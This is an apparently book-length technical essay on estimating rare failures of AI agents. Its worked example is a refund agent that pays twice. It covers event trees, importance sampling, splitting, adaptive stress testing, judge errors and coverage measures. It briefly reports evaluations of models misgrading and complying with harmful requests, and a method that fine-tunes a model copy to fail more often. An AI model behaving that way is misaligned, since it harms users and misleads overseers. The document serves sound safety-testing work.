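The last step matters because two replies that call the same tool can be worded differently, and that wording stays in the agent's context and can affect what it does ten steps later. A tester who continued from only one reply per group couldn't notice this. If 45 of 50 replies ask for approval and the tester continues from three of them, each run has a weight of 0.9/3 = 0.3.

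The groups also miss rare actions. If the agent pays despite a visible credit 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 replies does so, in which case the tree has no such branch. Seeing the mistake at least once with 95% probability takes 149 replies. A tester who runs the model on their own server can instead read the probability that the model assigns to each tool's name when it makes the choice. This can reveal very small probabilities, but they apply only to the reasoning that the model has written up to that point, so the tester still has to average over many different pieces of reasoning.

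Sampling every decision this way would be wasteful. If an episode has four model calls, drawing 50 replies at each step of a single path takes 200 calls, enough to run 50 complete episodes. It makes more sense to sample heavily just before a payment and draw one random reply at decisions that have little to do with any failure condition.

### What a cut-off leaves out

Trees grow so fast that a cut-off is unavoidable. If each of 20 steps has three possible outcomes, there are 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. Suppose that one outcome at each step is normal, and that the other two are anomalies with a probability of 1% each. The tester could then keep only the branches with few anomalies:

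| Anomalies allowed | Branches | Probability covered | Probability left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66.8% | 1 in 3 |
| Up to 1 | 41 | 94.0% | 1 in 17 |
| Up to 2 | 801 | 99.3% | 1 in 141 |
| Up to 3 | 9,921 | 99.94% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Up to 4 | 87,441 | 99.996% | 1 in 26,000 |
| Up to 5 | 583,569 | 99.9998% | 1 in 513,000 |

The 801 branches in the third row cover 99.3% of the probability, but a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could lie entirely in the remaining 0.7%, which is about 700 times larger. If none of the 801 branches fails, the tester knows only that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 141. Ruling out a 1-in-100,000 failure by running branches alone would take about 475,000 branches.

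A very low cut-off can be misleading for the same reason. With a cut-off of 2 in a million, the program drops every run at its third anomaly. Each dropped run has a probability of at most 1 in a million, but all 9,120 together make up the whole 1 in 141. Hakobyan and colleagues say the cut-off has to be low enough to have a negligible effect on the probability of key events. The running total of dropped probability shows whether the cut-off is low enough.

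The tester can sample from the 9,120 dropped runs instead of discarding them. This involves saving their states, drawing from them 1,000 times in proportion to their probabilities, and finishing each drawn run with the later outcomes left to chance. If none of these runs fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the dropped part contributes less than about 1 in 47,000 to the failure probability. This method uses 1,801 runs in total, while the tree alone requires 87,441 branches to get below 1 in 26,000.

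All these figures assume that anomalies are independent. If an outage raises the chance of an anomaly to 20% at every step after the first anomaly, the same 801 branches cover only 81.5% of the probability. A probability cut-off would then keep different branches, but only if the tester had included the outage in the model.

The branch probabilities of a language model are also rough estimates. If one of 50 sampled replies makes a payment it shouldn't, the estimate is 2%, but the true value could be from about 0.05% to 10.6%. A run may therefore fall below the cut-off just because the sample was small. Testers can guard against this by exempting runs close to a failure condition from the cut-off, such as those with two payment requests for one order. ADAPT's scheduler has a related option to run branches with severe consequences first.

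### Making thousands of sequences readable

Even a simple system can produce more sequences than anyone can read. *A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a July 2026 paper by O'Leary, Das and colleagues, describes a simulation of a heated water tank with three valves, each of which can stick open or closed. The simulation covered 20 hours in 30-minute steps and produced about 5,500 scenarios, with a total of about 82,000 points where the tree could branch.

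The researchers' viewer can hide every scenario that ends safely and expand the others one branch at a time. It also colours each point by a chosen quantity, such as the water level, so the user can see which scenarios go wrong quickly and which only near the end. The user can also see near misses, such as a tank that almost overflows. A near miss for the refund agent would be a credit that arrives just before the agent reads the order.

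Another approach is to reduce the tree before examining it. *Conditional Tree Reduction in the ADAPT Framework* describes a tool that extracts part of the tree according to rules set by the user. For example, a tester could extract only the runs in which the agent resent a payment after a timeout.

Grouping similar sequences can reveal patterns that nobody has thought of, whereas slicing helps only if the tester already knows what to look for. Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2018), in *Severe Accident Scenario Uncertainty Analysis using the Dynamic Event Tree Method*, simulated 500 versions of a power loss at a Japanese-modelled boiling water reactor, varying factors such as when the batteries ran out. They recorded the highest temperature in the core over time, and proposed grouping sequences by these temperature histories so that a few representatives could stand for the rest. The study was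 preliminary, and its probability distributions were assumed rather than drawn from plant data.

A refund has no temperature, but the order of its important events can serve the same purpose:

1. Separate the runs by the failure condition they meet.
2. In each run, keep only the events that read or change the records in that condition, and list them in order.
3. Merge the runs that have the same list, and add up their probabilities.
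4. For each group, show the total probability, the range of event times and the most probable run.

All 84 orderings with a double payment then reduce to one list, in which the first agent reads the order, the second agent credits it, and the first agent pays. Double payments after a lost response form a separate group, in which the agent pays, sees a timeout and pays again.

Grouping by final state alone would merge the two, although they need different repairs. An identifier that lets the payment software detect a repeated request would prevent the double payment after a timeout, but not the one involving a second agent, because that agent's credit would have its own identifier.

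The tester should sort the groups by money at risk as well as by probability, and read the groups that contain only one run. A single run adds almost nothing to the total, but it may be the only example of a failure the tester hasn't seen.

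## Finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A dynamic event tree works best when a small number of branches hold most of the failure probability. When the probability is spread over many branches, the tester can use plain Monte Carlo sampling, but this needs too many runs if failures are rare. Two older statistical methods, importance sampling and splitting, reduce the number of runs needed. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common and corrects the estimate afterwards. Splitting copies the runs that come closest to failure.

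### The cost of plain sampling

If a failure has probability *p* and the tester runs *N* episodes, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by *p*) is approximately

1 / √(*pN*)

Since *pN* is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires 10 million episodes. The table assumes that an episode costs $0.05:

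| Failure probability | Episodes for 50% error | Episodes for 10% error | Cost for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in 21,600 | 86,400 | 2.16 million | $108,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 400,000 | 10 million | $500,000 |

A long coding episode could easily cost $2, which would bring the last figure to $20 million. Estimating the rate to within 50% takes only one twenty-fifth as many episodes and is often good enough to decide whether a failure needs fixing.

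*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that developers still measure rare misbehaviour mainly by plain sampling. It gives the example of a 2025 evaluation by Schoen and colleagues that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. An evaluation of that size has a 76% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

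### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts only as much as its probability in the real world justifies. If *p*(*y*) is the real probability of run *y* and *q*(*y*) its probability under the proposal, the estimate from *N* runs is

(1/*N*) × Σ *w*(*yᵢ*) × *F*(*yᵢ*), with *w*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)

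where *F* is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every run that could fail in reality.

In the original refund example, the second agent credits the order at a random moment of the day, and a double payment occurs if that moment falls within the 4 seconds between A1 and A3. As a proposal, the tester could place the credit at a random moment in the minute after A1 in half of the runs, and at a random moment of the day in the other half. About 1 run in 30 then ends in a double payment. Each of these failures has the weight

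*w* = (1/86,400) / (½ × 1/60 + ½ × 1/86,400) = 1/720.5

Multiplying the failure rate by this weight gives the true rate, 1 in 21,600. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes about 2,900 runs instead of 2.16 million, and costs $145 instead of $108,000.

The method works with a hosted model because the tester doesn't need to know the language model's probabilities. The proposal changes only the event times, so the probability of the agent's replies, given those times, is the same in *p* and *q* and cancels out.

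### How a poor proposal misleads

Suppose 1% of refunds need a supervisor, which extends the gap from 4 to 604 seconds. The true probability of a double payment is then

(0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 604) / 86,400 = 1 in 8,640

and the few supervised refunds account for 60% of it. A tester who doesn't know this might place the credit within 10 seconds of A1 in 99% of runs, and anywhere in the day in the remaining 1%.

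In 10,000 runs, the tester would see about 4,000 double payments, nearly all within those 10 seconds, each with a weight of about 1 in 8,550. The estimate would be about 1 in 21,300, with an apparent error of only 1.2%, but the true value is almost two and a half times as high. The missing failures happen later in the supervised gap. Each has a weight of 100, but the 10,000 runs have only a 0.7% chance of including at least one. If one turns up, it raises the estimate to about 1 in 100, which is 87 times too high.

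A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which drops when a few weights are much larger than the rest. It would give no warning here, because the 4,000 observed failures all have the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that, for language models, the effective sample size can't reveal types of failure that the samples have missed.

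A better proposal distribution includes the supervisor. If half of the runs need a supervisor and the credit occurs at a random moment in the 15 minutes after A1, estimating the failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 7,100 runs, compared with about 864,000 under plain sampling.

### Splitting

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose a lost response leads to a lasting double payment only if four things happen, each with a probability of 5% once the previous one has happened:

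- The response to the first payment gets lost.
- The agent requests the payment again without checking the payment record.
- The payment software doesn't recognize the duplicate.
- The shop's automatic correction doesn't reverse it within the hour.

The overall probability is 0.05⁴, or 6.25 in a million. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Start 1,000 episodes and run each one until it reaches the first stage or ends. About 50 reach it.
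2. Save the state of those 50 and make 20 copies of each, so that there are 1,000 partial runs again. Each copy has one twentieth of the original's weight.
3. Continue every copy with new random numbers until it reaches the next stage or ends.
4. Repeat for the remaining stages and multiply the four fractions that passed.

If all the partial runs were independent, the relative error would be √(4 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 1,000)), or about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 2.1 million complete episodes for the same precision. Those episodes would cost $105,000 at $0.05 each, while the 4,000 partial runs cost at most $200.

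In practice the error is larger because copies of the same run share a history. For example, if the agent wrote early in a run that it would always retry a failed payment, all 20 copies of that run would request the payment again. If every run's history determined the outcome for all its copies, the second stage would depend on 50 independent cases instead of 1,000, and there would be an 8% chance that none of them passed, making the estimate zero.

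### Three methods from 2026

Researchers have only recently begun to use these methods on language models. In 2024, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues trained functions that steer partly written responses towards a chosen outcome. In 2025, Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next token, and Jones and colleagues forecast how the risk of rare behaviour grows as a model receives more queries. Three papers from 2026 build on this work.

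**Weighted ensemble sampling** is a form of splitting. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model responses. The method starts many responses to the same prompt with equal weights and pauses them at regular intervals. At each pause, it groups the responses by how likely they seem to be to lead to the rare outcome, then copies and removes responses until every group has about the same number. Each group keeps its total weight. If 990 of 1,000 responses look harmless and 10 look suspicious, the next round might have 500 of each, with the suspicious ones sharing a total weight of 1%. At the end, the weights of the responses with the rare outcome add up to its estimated probability. The estimate is correct on average however the groups are chosen, but poorly chosen groups make it imprecise.

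In the main test, a small model called TinyStories-33M continued a children's story, and the rare outcome was a continuation that a classifier scored as toxic, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best way of grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the classifier's score later, and needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the classifier's score throughout needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will turn toxic.

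Even with the best version, the standard deviation of a single estimate from 14,336 samples was about 1.6 times the true probability. The reference value came from about a million plain samples, only 13 of which were toxic stories. Its relative error is therefore about 28%, which is too large to separate methods whose average estimates differ by a few per cent.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often larger models comply with harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probabilities in their main results were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure with a moderate amount of compute. In two of the three categories, the estimates varied between the five runs at least as much as one would expect from plain sampling with the same number of responses.

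The method's samples remain usable if the definition of failure changes, because every response comes from the unmodified model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, their estimates stayed within 15% of the reference, while two methods tuned to the original threshold were off by about 60%.

**Iterative unalignment** is a form of importance sampling that draws responses from an altered copy of the model. Yang and colleagues train the copy to produce the rare outcome more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

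They tested it on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), with outputs of up to 50 tokens. In most of the 319 test events, a particular token appeared in the output, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately even at 1 in a billion. They aimed for estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts. For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples on GPT-2 Small with 50-token outputs, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including the time to train the copy, the method reduced computing time by a factor of about 950.

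The savings were much smaller for events involving several words. For three words in a fixed order with a probability of 1.25 in a million, the method was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling. For a sequence with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, it took about 59 times as much computing time as plain sampling, almost all of it for training. The two methods were equally efficient at a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000, close to that of the original double payment. When the words could appear in any order, the method was more efficient than plain sampling only for the rarest of the five events.

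These tests also gave the method a helpful training signal, because the researchers could directly reward the copy for making the target token more likely. For an agent, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step towards the failure, such as issuing a delete command. For the refund agent, that step would be writing a payment request while the order shows a credit.

**Multilevel splitting in activation space** addresses a different problem, in which the input is random and the model always picks its top-scoring token. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often a target token scores highest. They search over the model's internal activations just before it scores the tokens, rather than over texts. They keep the activations in which the target comes closest to scoring highest, make small random changes to them,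 and repeat until the target scores highest. They then multiply the fractions kept in each round to get the estimate.

The tests used models with one, two and four layers and probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Methods that searched through texts often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero, which Parulekar and Liu's method mostly avoided. Their method was more accurate than the best existing activation-based method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model under one measure. The older method did better when underestimates counted more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu warn that the result depends on an approximate model of the activations, and that some activations their method finds may not correspond to any real text.

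| Method | Models | Event probabilities | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 in the main story test; 0.25–3.8% for Llama | About 2 times at best in the story test |
| Iterative unalignment | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 | Under 1% to 1 in a billion | Over 800 times for very rare single tokens; below 1 for common word combinations |
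| Activation-space splitting | 1 to 4 layers | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | Main results compare it with other estimators |

For failures that fine-tuning has made rare, Reichherzer and colleagues use an alternative to all three. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to each token's probability, and keep going in the same direction past the original model until the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and how fast it is changing, then extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to complete a line of code that compares two secret tokens, and it failed if it used an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses and a larger number of unlabelled ones, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference, for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The method assumes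 that the trend measured where failures are common continues to where they are rare.

### From single responses to whole episodes

All of these experiments estimate the probability of a single response or token. Yang and colleagues mention agents that delete databases as motivation, and Parulekar and Liu leave failures over several steps to future work. Published tests on complete tool-use episodes are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the savings would carry over to them.

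Splitting requires copying the environment as well as the model's context, which the simulated shop's snapshots make possible. Each copy also needs new random numbers for the agent and for any event that hasn't happened yet. If the snapshot's queue already contains a credit due at 4 seconds and the tester leaves it there, all 20 copies will receive the credit at 4 seconds. The tester has to redraw the credit's arrival time for each copy, conditional on the credit not having arrived by the time of the snapshot.

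Finding a progress measure that anticipates the failure is harder. The number of payments doesn't work, because it stays at zero or one until the double payment happens. The toxicity score in the story test had the same weakness. Better signs for the refund agent would be an unanswered payment request, a second agent that has opened the order, or a plan to retry in the agent's reasoning. *SCARCE* (2026) instead learns its progress measure from data, because writing one by hand requires detailed knowledge of the failure. It uses internal activations too, from the safety filter Llama-Guard-3-8B.

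Altering the model becomes less practical as episodes get longer, because each episode's weight is a product of probability ratios, one per token. Suppose each ratio differs from 1 by about 5%, at random and independently of the others. The effective sample size is then about 88% of the number of episodes at 50 tokens each, but only about 0.7% at 2,000 tokens, so 1,000 of the longer episodes would have an effective sample size of about seven. Altering the model only at one decision, such as whether to pay, would avoid most of this loss.

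Limited access to the model narrows the choice further. The activation-based methods need the model's internal states, and iterative unalignment requires the tester to be able to change its weights. Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the model's full next-token probabilities before and after fine-tuning. A tester using a hosted model usually has none of these, but can still use importance sampling on event times, and splitting with progress measured from the shop's records and the agent's visible output.

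This may be enough when the rarity comes mostly from outside events. If the tester puts the credit into the 4-second gap in every run and 90 of 100 runs end in a double payment, the estimate is 0.9/21,600, or 1 in 24,000. Its relative error is about 3% if the gap always lasts 4 seconds. Plain sampling would need about 22 million episodes for that precision. Controlling the event times doesn't help in the hard cases, where the agent's own choice is rare, such as paying despite a visible credit once in 100,000 episodes.

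### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes a tester wants to find the most likely way for a failure to happen before estimating how often it happens. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to do this, in which a program improves its choices through rewards. The paper applies the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft come too close to each other.

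The failure condition was a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator contained models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, which made it too complicated for the search program to control every detail. The program therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators:

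1. At each step, the search program supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to generate the next random events.
2. The program receives the logarithm of those events' probability as a reward, so unlikely events cost more.
3. A run that ends without a near collision receives an unlimited penalty.
4. The program tries many sequences of seeds and concentrates on those with the highest total reward.

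Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path to failure with the highest total reward is the most probable one the search has found. In the refund example, one path consists of a lost response, a repeated request and payment software that fails to detect the duplicate. The figures from the event tree give this path a probability of 6 in 10,000 and a total reward of −7.4. The path in which the credit falls in the 4-second gap has a probability of 1 in 21,600 and a total reward of −10.0, so the search would rank the path with the lost response higher.

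The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but the existing system, TCAS, did not. The comparison increased their confidence that ACAS X would be safer overall, and the results became part of the case for its certification.

Published uses of this method on language-model planners are hard to find too. One obstacle is that calculating the reward requires the probability of every random event, including the model's replies, and hosted models may not supply probabilities for their replies. A tester could let the search choose only the outside events, repeat each promising sequence 20 or 30 times, and use the share of runs that fail as the agent's part of the probability.

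### Why a search result is not a frequency

The most probable path to a failure can account for little of the failure's total probability. If one path has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and another 1,000 similar paths each have a probability of 1 in a million, the search will report the first, although the others together are 100 times as likely. A path's probability also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. The credit has a 1 in 21,600 chance of falling somewhere in the 4-second gap, but only a 1 in 86.4 million chance of falling in any particular millisecond of it.

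The share of search runs that fail is also a poor estimate of how often failures occur in normal use, because it mainly reflects how good the search has become at producing them. To estimate that frequency from search runs, the tester must weight them as in importance sampling, which requires that the search had some chance of reaching every possible failure.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) likewise separates estimating how often rare events occur from exploring what they look like. A failing path found by search can still help with the estimate by suggesting a proposal or a set of stages. If the path's probability is known, it is also a lower bound on the total failure probability.

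### Judge errors at low failure rates

False alarms from a language-model judge distort these estimates even if the judge is ten times as accurate as in the earlier example. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of good episodes and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a million episodes contain about 10 real failures and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the judge catches every real failure, the measured failure rate is about 101 times the true rate.

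Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem. To estimate the true rate to within 10%, the tester would have to know both the share of episodes flagged and the false-alarm rate to within about 1 in a million. Measuring either that precisely takes about a billion episodes.

A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the two judges' errors were independent, both would flag a good episode about once in a million, leaving one false alarm for every 10 real failures. But an unusual transcript that confuses one model may well confuse another. If the second judge also wrongly flags 10% of the first judge's false alarms, about 100 false alarms remain for every 10 real failures.

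People can check the 1,010 flagged episodes instead. At three minutes each, this takes about 50 hours, which may be acceptable for a single estimate. For the refund agent, a fixed check of the payment records is faster and more reliable. The rare-event experiments with the most trustworthy reference values also used fixed rules. Reichherzer and colleagues used a parser to identify the insecure comparison in their main example, and Yang and colleagues mostly checked for particular tokens.

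Importance sampling and splitting don't remove judge errors, and can even sample them more often. If the judge's verdict defines the failure, these methods sample more of whatever the judge flags, including harmless transcripts that look suspicious. They then accurately estimate how often the judge flags a transcript. In the story test, for example, the result was the probability that the classifier would call a story toxic, which may differ from the probability that a reader would.

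A language-model judge is much safer as a progress measure for splitting. If it wrongly flags a partial run, the tester wastes some copies on that run, but the weights keep the estimate correct on average. The tester can therefore use the judge to choose which runs to copy and the payment records to determine which runs failed.

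## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

A search that has found nothing new for a week may have tested everything that matters or repeated the same few sequences. To tell which, the tester needs to measure coverage, or how much of the space of possible sequences the search has tried. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for measuring coverage, so each project relies on its own judgement.

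Existing tests often leave large gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined conditions in agents' programs that depend on the model's output. Conditions about tool actions were the best-tested group, yet the tests exercised both outcomes for only 63 of these 165 conditions (38%).

### Five measures and what they miss

Each measure compares what the runs exercised with what was possible. The last two columns give the minimum number of runs needed for full coverage of the refund by that measure, and the minimum number of those runs that must include an ordering with a double payment.

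| Measure | What the tester counts | Total for the refund | Runs for full marks | Runs with a double payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events exercised | Listed events that occurred | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordered pairs | Pairs of events, in each possible order | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Events in agent states | External events at each stage of the agent's work | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Classes of orderings | Groups of equivalent orderings | 27 | 27 | 9 |
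| Probability simulated | Total probability of the classes run | 100% | 27 | 9 |

**Events exercised** identifies only the kinds of event that the tests leave out entirely. The refund example scores 3/8 because E1, E2 and E3 cover three of the eight kinds on the working list.

The seven events form 7 × 6 = 42 **ordered pairs**, or 36 without the six that would reverse the agent's own steps. Two runs can cover all 36 if one puts the three external events before A1 and the other puts them after A4 in the opposite order, but the credit never falls between A1 and A3 in either run.

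Covering every ordered triple of events solves this problem. *Testing Event Sequences*, from the US standards institute NIST, provides ready-made lists of tests that together put any three events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. Ten events have 3,628,800 orderings, but 14 tests cover all their triples. For the refund, where the agent's steps have a fixed order, nine well-chosen runs cover every possible triple, and two of them allow a double payment. If the agent makes that mistake in 20% of such runs, there is a 64% chance that neither run shows it.

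In *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) used such a list to test a mission-critical system in which people connect several devices to a laptop by hand. They found several errors that depended on more than the order of any two events, so covering only pairs would have missed them. Their method assumes that each event happens once, but an agent may repeat a step many times.

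**Events in agent states** pairs each of the three external events with each of the five positions before, between and after the agent's steps. Five runs can cover all 15 pairs if each run places all three events at a different position. Those runs would miss a failure that occurs only when a credit falls between A1 and A2 and an expiry falls between A2 and A3. Position also leaves out much of the agent's state, such as a plan to retry.

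Some measures count only which parts of the agent's workflow the tests exercise. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) derived 403 test targets from ten workflows, including agents, permitted and forbidden tools, and routes for delegating work. This shows which parts no test has reached, but a test set could cover every target without changing when any outside event happens.

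Coverage measured in **classes of orderings** should be reported with the number of runs per class. If the agent pays twice in 2% of runs where the ordering allows it, running each class once has a 17% chance of revealing the failure.

**Probability simulated** can be high even when the search has missed a rare failure, just as a dynamic event tree can miss one by cutting off unlikely branches. If the second agent acts once a day at a random moment, the 18 classes without a double payment hold 99.995% of the probability, so a search could simulate all 18 and still miss the double payment.

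### The limit after a series without failures

If a failure has probability *p*, the chance of *N* independent runs without one is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately

3 / *N*

at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 2,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.15%, or 1 in 667. Getting the limit down to the original rate of double payments, 1 in 21,600, takes about 64,800 clean runs.

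The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the simulation places the credit at a random moment of the day, 2,000 runs have a 91% chance of containing no double payment. But if in reality one customer message triggers both agents, the true rate is 1 in 15, or 44 times the limit.

The runs must also be independent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a software package for testing agents, warns that cached responses and model updates during a test can violate this assumption. Branching several runs from the same saved history can also violate it. For example, 2,000 clean runs that share 50 saved histories may provide little more evidence than 50 independent clean runs, which give an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate.

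### Estimating how much behaviour remains unseen

The 3/*N* limit covers only failures that the tester has defined. To estimate the chance of any new kind of behaviour, including a failure nobody has thought of, the tester can use the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies it to software by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The chance that the next run is of a new kind is approximately

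*f₁* / *N*

where *f₁* is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, imagine removing one of the *N* runs at random. Its kind is missing from the others only if it occurred once, which has probability *f₁*/*N*. The next run is in nearly the same position relative to the runs before it.

If 30 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 runs, the estimate is 1.5%, so the tester can expect about three new kinds in the next 200 runs. *Assurances in Software Testing* adds that if no error has appeared, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes one. Here that bound is ten times the 3/*N* limit, but it includes failures that no written condition describes, as long as someone examines each new kind.

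The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. The same 2,000 runs could give any of these estimates:

| Two runs are the same kind if they have the same | Kinds seen once | Chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Final number of payments | 0 | 0% |
| Sequence of events that read or change the refund's records | 30 | 1.5% |
| Full transcript | 2,000 | 100% |

The middle definition is the most useful because runs of the same kind will usually need the same repair. The tester should choose the definition before looking at the results, since a coarser definition always makes the search look more complete.

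### Why adaptive search breaks both estimates

*STADS* (2018), which develops the species approach in more detail, assumes that the chance of producing each kind stays roughly constant during testing. A search that learns from earlier runs violates this assumption. If the search repeats every new sequence once to confirm it, no kind will have occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls to zero regardless of how many kinds remain undiscovered.

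Full enumeration causes the opposite error. If the tester runs each of the refund's 210 orderings once, each of the 210 runs produces a kind seen only once, so the estimate is 100% even though no new ordering is left to find.

The 3/*N* limit doesn't hold for an adaptive search, because the search doesn't sample events at the rates they occur in use. It might spend 1,900 of 2,000 runs on lost responses because these looked promising early on, leaving 100 runs for everything else. PCT's random priorities keep the runs independent, but the limit then applies to the mix of orderings that PCT generates.

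The remedy is to set aside part of the budget for random runs from a fixed distribution and calculate both estimates from those runs alone. The adaptive search can use the rest.

### AgentAssay's state-coverage formula

Bhardwaj's package measures coverage of tools, decision paths, states, extreme input values and models. For states, it uses the formula

coverage = 1 − e^(−*n*/*λ*)

where *n* is the number of distinct simplified states seen and *λ* is the number expected for that type of agent, which the tester estimates from earlier runs. If the tests reach 40 states, coverage is 86% with *λ* = 20, 55% with *λ* = 50 and 18% with *λ* = 200. Bhardwaj acknowledges a "chicken-and-egg problem", because the tester needs test results to set the constant that judges the tests.

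The percentage is misleading even when the constant *λ* is correct. The refund has 40 combinations of completed events. If each combination counts as a state and *λ* is 40, a search that reaches all 40 scores 63%. Testers can still use the formula to compare two test sets for the same agent, as long as *λ* and the definition of a state stay the same.

The path measure divides the number of paths seen, *d*, by an estimated total, *d* + *f₁*²/(2*f₂*), where *f₁* and *f₂* are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 120 paths, of which 30 occurred once and 15 twice, the estimated total is 150 and coverage is 80%. The measure's weakness is that a path contains only the agent's own actions. An ordinary refund and a double payment caused by the second agent both follow A1, A2, A3, A4, so they count as the same path.

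Bhardwaj also claims that tests with higher coverage find more faults, citing an experiment of 5,250 runs. The reported results cover token use, cost and response times, and the experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

### An audit of tool-call safety tests

Another approach is to generate new tests and see whether the existing ones had already covered the problems they reveal. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, did this for three sets of agent safety tests, using four simulated environments from each, such as email, health and online shopping. The audit had three stages:

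1. A language model turned each existing unsafe case into a safety rule. The researchers reduced these to a short list that was enough to make the agent pass the existing tests.
2. A language model wrote 500 new test cases per environment, made up of 25 patterns of tool use with 20 user scenarios each.
3. The agent received the rules one at a time. Any new case that was still unsafe after the last rule counted as uncovered.

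The uncovered share ranged from 12.8% to 78% with GPT-4o mini, from 5.6% to 63.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 10.2% to 34.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues summarize these results as more than 20% uncovered, but the share was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model.

The measure also combines gaps in the tests with weaknesses in the agent. In another comparison across five environments, the uncovered share was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B. Because the existing tests were the same for both models, much of the difference probably reflects how well each model applied the rules to new situations. The main judge of whether a run was unsafe was reportedly 91.5% accurate, so labelling errors could account for a large part of GPT-5's small share.

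When the researchers increased the number of new cases, the uncovered share rose and then levelled off. The levelling off may mean only that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases. The new cases varied the user's request and the chain of tool calls but not the timing of outside events, so the audit can't measure how well the tests cover orderings.

### Measuring detection with planted faults

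A more direct way to evaluate a search is to plant known faults and count how many it finds:

1. One person makes copies of the simulated shop, plants one ordering fault in each and leaves a few copies unchanged.
2. Another person, who doesn't know the faults, runs the search on every copy with the usual budget.
3. They report the share found, separately for faults that need one, two and three ordering constraints, and count false alarms in the unchanged copies.

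Khan's four kinds of conflict make good candidates. An agent may act on an outdated value, call a tool that is no longer available, rely on another agent's work that has since been withdrawn, or make calls that take effect in the wrong order. In a constructed example of the first kind, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. While it is drafting, the user moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books the flight for the 14th.

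A small set of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the search's detection rate. If the search finds 17 of 20, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Zhang and colleagues had to disguise traces of the artificial bugs in RaceBench's code so that their language model couldn't locate the bugs directly.

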